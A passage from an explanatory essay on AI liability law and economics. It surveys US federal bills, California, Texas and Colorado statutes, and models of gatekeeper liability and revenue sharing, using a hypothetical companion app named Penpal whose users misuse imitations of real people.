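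The bill would weaken the protection that contracts give providers. It would void terms that waive people's rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm caused by AI, including terms in contracts between developers and deployers. OpenAI might then be unable to rely on the clause that makes its customers responsible for their end users.

A newer proposal deals with hacking by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley promoted it at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the day after announcing it. By 1 October he and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced the bill, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. It is called the AI Agent Accountability Act, and 葉 reports that it would amend the main federal law against hacking:

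- The *operator* of an agent would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.
- The *developer* would face both if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.

The developer's liability depends on capability, knowledge and precautions. It isn't clear whether a model's provider would count as the developer. If a debt collector builds an agent on the provider's model and the agent breaks into a hospital's records, the provider could argue that the debt collector developed the agent. The bill wouldn't help the colleague in any case, since nobody hacked her.

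Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, urged Congress to go further and make developers strictly liable. He also warned that existing hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. Strict liability would remove the need to prove intent, but a careful company could then owe as much as a careless one, as with Amazon's exploding batteries.

Other proposals are less developed or narrower:

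- The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
- The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would require large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to audits, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains.
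- The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with them. It passed the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).
- The CLAIM Act, which Trahan released as a draft on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as reported by Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

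The last of these is the most promising for someone like the colleague, because she is not a customer of Penpal or the provider. But the draft covers harm done by AI agents, and a character that writes what a subscriber asks for may not count as an agent.

### State laws

States have gone further than Congress, and they disagree about who should be responsible for misuse. A Texas law in force since January 2026 bans developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging people to harm themselves, but a company isn't liable under it merely because someone else used its system in a prohibited way. If Penpal and its provider had no forbidden purpose, the man alone would be responsible under the Texas law.

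California places most duties on the company that deals with the public. Its law on companion chatbots, also in force since January 2026, applies to the operator that offers the chatbot to users. Penpal would have to tell people they are talking to AI when they might otherwise be misled, have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and take extra steps to protect children. People injured by violations can claim at least $1,000 for each one. The provider has these duties only if it runs a companion app itself.

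Two other California laws can affect providers more directly. One prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the provider and Penpal can still blame each other. The other concerns deepfake pornography sites. A company that supplies a service that such a site needs to operate can be liable if it receives evidence of what the site is doing and keeps supplying the service for more than 30 days. The law doesn't require the supplier to search for such evidence, and it wouldn't cover the colleague's transcripts, which contain no images.

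Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI, which legislators reopened before it took effect, divided the work more evenly. As first passed, it required developers to take reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination and to give deployers the information they needed. Deployers had to assess the system's effects in their own setting, so each company would have examined what it was best placed to understand.

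Some of these state laws may not last, because the proposed Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

California also uses revenue to decide which developers of very powerful models have the heaviest safety duties. Those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The source of the revenue doesn't matter, so a developer that earns $600 million in token fees is over the threshold, while one that has trained an equally powerful model but earns $400 million, entirely from shares of its deployers' revenue, is under it.

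## Would duties tied to revenue sharing make AI applications safer?

None of the main AI laws gives a provider heavier duties for taking a percentage of a deployer's revenue, but a legislature could pass one that did, to counter the provider's motive to overlook misuse. Whether such a law would protect people like the colleague depends on how companies react. Economists and legal scholars have studied this kind of reaction in other businesses since the early 1980s.

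### When it helps to make one company answer for another

An accountant who refuses to approve false accounts can stop a fraud without calling the police. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) gave the name *gatekeeper liability* to rules that hold people liable when they could have disrupted misconduct by withholding their cooperation. The paper is about people who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries. A provider fits that description fairly well, since Penpal's characters can't reply without a model and Penpal keeps most of the subscription money.

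Two years earlier, Sykes had asked in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* when it is efficient to make a business answer for the wrongs of people it employs or contracts with, including franchisees and independent contractors. The answer depends largely on how easily the two sides can negotiate over risk. Suppose a court makes the provider pay $20,000 for something Penpal could have prevented. If both companies are solvent and can negotiate easily, the provider raises Penpal's fees by $20,000 or makes Penpal repay it. Penpal then has the same bill, and the same reason to be careful, as if the court had made it pay directly.

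The choice of defendant matters more when the company that did wrong can't pay. If Penpal has $30,000 in the bank and its carelessness does $100,000 of harm, it has little reason to worry about the last $70,000. Making the provider liable gives a solvent company a reason to worry about the full $100,000. According to Kraakman's (1998) survey of the research, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, the case for this is stronger when the solvent company can monitor or control the other. If it can't, making it liable is unlikely to prevent accidents and may reduce safety, because the careless company now expects to pay less. Liability can still raise the price of a harmful activity, so people do less of it.

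A provider that runs its own model can refuse a message, and many deployers are small companies that couldn't pay large damages, so there is a case for making the provider liable. But liability may do less to prevent deliberate abuse, because a deployer that wants to allow it can switch to another provider or download a model.

The form of payment isn't on these lists, although benefit plays a small part in employers' liability. An employer is usually liable for what an employee does at least partly for the employer's benefit. Kraakman links this rule to the employer's ability to change the employee's incentives by contract. A provider that negotiates a percentage has some of that ability, since it could refuse to share revenue from a tier that lets users imitate real people.

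### What policing costs the provider

Under the earlier contract, Penpal pays the provider 15 percent of its $1 million monthly revenue, $200,000 of which comes from misuse. The provider would lose $30,000 a month by stopping the misuse. Suppose the checks cost another $10,000, and the misuse does $100,000 of harm to people outside the app.

Let *f* be the fraction of the harm that the provider expects to pay for. Policing costs it $40,000 in total and saves it $100,000 × *f* in damages, so it makes money by policing when

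100,000*f* > 10,000 + 30,000, or *f* > 0.4.

With a flat fee, the provider loses no income when the misusers leave, so *f* only has to exceed 0.1. A revenue share without liability therefore weakens the incentive to police, which is the best economic argument for attaching a duty to the share. But a token fee can weaken the incentive even more. In the table, misusers generate 35 percent of the tokens, as in the earlier example, and each million tokens costs the provider $1 to process.

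| Contract | Income lost by policing | *f* must exceed | *f* must exceed, counting savings on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $0 | 0.1 | No liability needed |
| 15% revenue share | $30,000 | 0.4 | 0.225 |
| $3 per million tokens | $52,500 | 0.625 | 0.45 |

The provider with a flat fee saves $17,500 on computing by stopping the misuse, more than the $10,000 the checks cost. A law that applied only to providers that share revenue would leave out the provider with the strongest motive to do nothing.

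The fraction depends on what happens in practice as well as on the law. A statute might make providers liable for all the harm, but if victims prove their cases for only a fifth of it, *f* is 0.2. Without the savings on computing, that fraction would be enough to make a provider police use if it charged a flat fee, but not if it took a 15 percent share of revenue.

The calculation assumes that the checks stop all the misuse without driving away anyone else, and that the provider cares only about money and suffers no bad publicity. If the checks stop only half the misuse, the threshold rises to 0.5 for the revenue share and 0.2 for the flat fee. Bad publicity would lower both thresholds.

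The size of the share matters too. If the provider takes a fraction *s* of Penpal's revenue, it polices when

*f* > (10,000 + 200,000*s*) ÷ 100,000.

At a 20 percent share the threshold is 0.5, and at 45 percent it reaches 1. With any larger share, even a provider that had to pay for all the harm would make more money by letting the misuse continue. Penpal is already in that position because it keeps 85 percent of the revenue and would lose $170,000 by stopping the misuse. The provider is the better gatekeeper because it has less revenue to lose, but it becomes less suited to the role as its share grows.

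The two companies might also make a deal. A provider that is liable for all the harm gains $60,000 a month by policing, while Penpal loses $170,000. Penpal could offer the provider $100,000 a month not to police, and both companies would be better off. Liability for damages lets the companies allow misuse as long as they pay for the harm, and in this example the misusers pay them more than the harm costs. A duty that a regulator can enforce by order is harder to avoid this way, because paying the victims doesn't fulfill it.

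### Bargaining over a share

The policing example takes the share as given, but companies choose it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model that choice in three steps. A provider and a deployer first agree on the provider's share, *s*. The provider then brings the technology to a performance level *a*₀, and the deployer improves it to *a*₁. Revenue depends on the final level:

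provider's profit = *s* × revenue(*a*₁) − cost of reaching *a*₀

deployer's profit = (1 − *s*) × revenue(*a*₁) − cost of going from *a*₀ to *a*₁

In the simplest version, revenue equals *a*₁ and each company's cost is a constant times the square of its improvement. If the constants are *c*₀ for the provider and *c*₁ for the deployer, the companies choose

*a*₀ = *s* ÷ 2*c*₀ and *a*₁ = *a*₀ + (1 − *s*) ÷ 2*c*₁.

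Each company therefore does more work when it keeps more of the revenue. Suppose improvements cost the provider twice as much as the deployer, with *c*₀ = 2 and *c*₁ = 1. A provider that could dictate the terms would take two thirds of the revenue and earn a profit of 1/6. If it took all the revenue, the deployer would do no work, and the provider's profit would fall to 1/8. Revenue sharing can thus get the other company to contribute. Laufer and colleagues use this to explain why Apple lets outside developers build and sell iPhone apps.

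The model covers only performance and leaves out harm and liability. If subscribers pay more for convincing imitations of real people, making them more convincing counts as an improvement. The model can therefore help explain why a provider might want a share of revenue, but not whether that share makes anyone safer.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, adapt the model to safety. In its simplest form, the provider brings the technology to a safety level *b*₀, the deployer raises it to *b*₁, and revenue is *r* × *b*₁:

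provider's profit = *s* × *r* × *b*₁ − *c*₀ × *b*₀²

deployer's profit = (1 − *s*) × *r* × *b*₁ − *c*₁ × (*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company. Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. With no rule, the provider brings safety to 0.25 and the deployer raises it to 0.5. If the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach 0.49, just below the level reached without a rule, the provider stops investing because it knows the deployer must make up the difference. The deployer then raises safety from 0 to 0.49 by itself and stops there. The provider's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the deployer's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005, barely enough to keep it in business.

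A lower minimum can reduce safety more. With an equal split, a minimum of 0.38 would bring safety down to 0.38. A larger provider share also widens the range of minimums that reduce safety, from between 0.45 and 0.5 when the provider takes 20 percent to between 0.375 and 0.5 under the equal split. In the paper's own example, the companies renegotiate the share after the rule is introduced, and safety again falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

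Rules for both companies can avoid this. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies wouldn't reach these levels without rules, because each would be tempted to invest less once the other had committed. This supports giving providers duties of their own when deployers have them. It also somewhat supports stronger duties for providers with larger revenue shares, though the model doesn't compare a revenue share with a token fee.

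The result applies better to some kinds of safety than others. In the model, safer products earn more, as a homework tutor might if it made fewer mistakes. But the man with the transcripts would leave if Penpal became safer for his colleague. A rule can backfire only if it sets a minimum below the level of safety companies would have reached without it. Where companies do nothing voluntarily to protect outsiders, even a weak rule can't make them do less.

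### Fees and investment in safer models

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a paper by Nikita Tsoy, compares two kinds of fee, though neither is a revenue share. Under the *token fee*, the provider earns a margin on each token. Under what Tsoy calls a *subscription*, deployers pay the running cost of each token plus a lump sum. If Penpal had a subscription, the provider would make no extra profit from heavy misusers, and *f* would only have to exceed 0.1 in the policing example.

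The provider first invests in *n* examples of safety training data and then negotiates fees with *m* competing deployers. Each deployer can add examples of its own. The provider's data suits their applications less well, so *n* of its examples are worth only *n*^ρ of theirs, with ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, for example, 10,000 of the provider's examples do as much good as 100 of a deployer's. As long as the deployers also invest, the provider chooses

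*n* = (*m* × φ × *z* × ρ × λ ÷ λₚ)^(1 ÷ (1 − ρ)),

unless this comes to less than the model's starting level. Here φ is the provider's bargaining power, and λ and λₚ are what an example costs a deployer and the provider. The term *z* is 1 for a subscription and less than 1 for a token fee.

The industry as a whole would do best if φ and *z* were both 1. The provider invests less because it pays for the data but splits the benefit with the deployers. Under a subscription, with ρ at 0.5 and bargaining power split equally, it collects a quarter of the ideal amount of data.

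The token fee reduces this further because it raises the deployer's cost per sale, and the deployer then loses business to competitors. In an example with five deployers whose products are moderately similar, *z* is 6/7. Each extra dollar of token fees costs a deployer about $1.17, and the provider collects 27 percent less safety data than under a subscription. A revenue share also takes part of each additional sale, so it might have a similar effect, but the paper doesn't test this.

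The choice of fee may not affect public safety. As long as the deployers are still investing in safety, they make up exactly what the provider leaves out, so the finished products are equally safe under either fee. The choice changes the total investment in safety only when the provider invests so much that the deployers stop.

#### Why this model doesn't backfire

In Tsoy's model, the provider never invests less when deployers are required to meet a minimum level of safety. The paper attributes the difference from *The Backfiring Effect* to that model's simpler costs and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. The timing of the payment agreement probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix the share before the provider invests, so a provider that does nothing still collects its percentage. In Tsoy's, they negotiate the fee after the provider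 invests, so a provider that left more work to the deployers would get less. A percentage fixed for five years is more like Laufer and colleagues' arrangement, while a token price that the companies revisit every few months is more like Tsoy's.

In an extension, the provider charges a token fee and is liable for accidents. If the regulator only moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match. Profits and safety stay the same, as with the $20,000 that the provider passed back to Penpal. New liability, by contrast, gives the companies more reason to prevent accidents but leaves them less profit to invest. Safety improves when training can prevent most of the harm.

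Much of the harm to the colleague would count as new liability, because nobody but the man is likely to pay for it now. But the model concerns routine accidents that become rarer with more training data, and it assumes deployers can pay what they owe. It doesn't cover catastrophic risks or a user who rewrites his prompts until one gets through.

### Ways around the duty

Penpal's provider could avoid a duty tied to revenue shares by switching to a token fee that brought in the same $150,000. With heavy misusers, the provider would then police only if *f* exceeded 0.625, instead of 0.4, so the law would have made it less willing to police. Switching to a flat fee would make it more willing, but switching to a token fee is easier because providers already publish token prices.

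Lawyers could also disguise a revenue share as a per-token price. Suppose Penpal's contract sets the price at $3 per million tokens in months when Penpal earns $1 million, and $2.40 in months when it earns $800,000. If Penpal uses 50 billion tokens either way, it pays $150,000 or $120,000, which is 15 percent of its revenue in both cases. A legislature could define revenue sharing broadly enough to cover this, but it would then have to decide whether ordinary discounts for struggling customers also count.

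A provider might build the application itself. It would then know its users and deal with complaints directly, and it could no longer blame Penpal. But it would keep all the revenue from misuse, which would give it a stronger motive to ignore that misuse than any share would. Independent deployers would lose business, and some of them might have run the app more carefully.

Providers could also turn away customers that are lawful but risky. Suppose a provider earns $4,000 a month from a small app that lets widowed people talk to a character based on their late spouse. If the duty requires checks that cost $10,000 a month, the provider loses money by keeping the app, even if nobody misuses it. Card networks and their processors have dropped lawful businesses for similar reasons.

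#### Choosing not to know

Providers may avoid finding out about misuse, and this response may be the hardest to prevent. Kraakman describes research by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen on companies that are liable whether or not they were careful. When such a company monitors for wrongdoing, it prevents some but also produces evidence about the rest.

Suppose victims can prove their cases for only a fifth of the $100,000 of harm, so a provider that charges a flat fee expects to pay $20,000 in damages. It could spend $10,000 on checks that halve the harm, but every remaining victim could then use the records from those checks to win. The provider would pay $50,000 in damages plus $10,000 for the checks. It therefore saves $40,000 by not running them, while the public suffers an extra $50,000 of harm.

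One remedy is to make the provider liable only if it fails to take reasonable steps to monitor use. Checking then costs it $10,000, and not checking still costs $20,000, so it checks. But a provider with a 15 percent revenue share would also lose $15,000 of income from the misuse it stopped. Checking would cost it $25,000 in total, so it would still choose not to check. To change that, the law would have to add a fine of more than $5,000 a month for failing to check, or make the failure easier to prove.

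Under this remedy, a provider that has monitored reasonably pays nothing for the harm that still occurs, so it may sell more of a dangerous service than it would if it paid for all the harm. Courts can also misjudge what monitoring is reasonable. Kraakman discusses mixed rules that try to avoid both problems, such as a penalty for failing to monitor combined with a smaller liability for whatever harm remains. Another option is to stop victims from using a company's own audits against it, though this could leave the colleague without the evidence she needs.

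### Control, knowledge and scale

A duty could instead depend on control, and apply to any company that can refuse a request before the model answers it. It would cover Penpal's provider under every contract in the table, whatever the price. The duty would pass to the host if a separate company ran the model, or to Penpal if it ran a downloaded copy. According to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, deployers that rely on downloaded models also tend to have less safety overall, because they no longer benefit from the provider's continuing investment.

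A duty based on *knowledge* takes less work to meet, because a provider that has received the colleague's complaint already knows which account to examine. It would not help victims who never find out that a model was involved. It also gives providers a reason to avoid learning about misuse, unless the law covers what they should have known and gives outsiders a way to complain.

A more limited duty could apply as soon as a provider suspects wrongdoing. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal, modelled on rules against money laundering, to make gatekeepers report suspected wrongdoing by their clients to a regulator. They wouldn't have to stop it themselves, and their existing liability would remain. A provider that noticed Penpal selling a "Real People" plan could meet this duty by reporting it, without deciding alone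 whether to cut off 100,000 subscribers. But a provider that feared punishment for missing something might report every deployer with a companion app, and perhaps send the regulator many private conversations.

*Scale* is most useful for deciding how much checking to require. Checks that cost $10,000 a month would cost Penpal 10 cents for each of its 100,000 subscribers. The same checks would cost an app with 500 subscribers $20 for each one, twice the price of a subscription. But size is a poor guide to danger, since a nudify app with 500 users may do more harm than a spelling tutor with a million. A legislature could base the duty on control, require large services to search for misuse, and require companies of every size to act on credible warnings.

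Several companies may have some control over the same application. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article about securities fraud, criticises earlier research for assuming that only one gatekeeper acts on each transaction. Penpal's provider, cloud host, app store and card processor could each stop some of the misuse, but each might do less because it expects the others to act. A law would have to specify what each company must check.

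### Inspections, indemnities, insurance and withheld money

Much of this policing would happen through contracts. *The New Gatekeepers* describes how regulators make companies reserve a right to inspect their business partners and pressure those that break the rules. It warns that a badly designed system would give those companies a great deal of unaccountable power. For example, if a provider used its inspections to get Penpal's subscribers banned, the subscribers would need a right to appeal.

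An *indemnity* is a promise to repay someone else's losses. If Penpal indemnifies the provider and can pay in full, *f* falls to zero, and the provider has no financial reason to police. If Penpal has only $30,000, the provider still bears $70,000 of the $100,000, which is enough for it to police under the 15 percent share. The richer the deployer, then, the more its indemnity can weaken a liability rule. A legislature could limit such promises, or back the duty with fines that the provider isn't allowed to pass on.

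Insurance makes it more likely that victims get paid. Sykes points out that a company with many agents can often buy it more cheaply than the agents can, because the company brings the insurer an existing pool of risks. A provider with thousands of deployers could do the same for them. But if the premium is $20,000 a month whatever the provider does, the insurance removes the provider's reason to police use. To restore that reason under the 15 percent share, the insurer would have to charge at least $40,000 a month less when the provider runs effective checks than when it doesn't.

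The provider could also require a deposit from Penpal and return it if no serious complaints prove justified. Sykes explains why such incentives are useful when one side can't observe how careful the other is, and why they often fall short. A deployer with no money can't pay a large penalty, and one that dislikes risk will want better terms in return. Penpal might also try to get its deposit back by making complaints harder to file.

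Taking away the provider's share of revenue from misuse would deal more directly with the motive that revenue sharing creates. Suppose the provider had to pay its 15 percent of any such revenue into a fund for victims. If all the misuse were discovered, the provider would lose the $30,000 whether or not it policed, and the threshold for *f* would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, the same as for a flat fee. If only a fifth were discovered, the provider would expect to keep $24,000 by not policing, and the threshold would fall only to 0.34. The same rule could apply to token fees, since the provider can count the tokens that an abusive account used.
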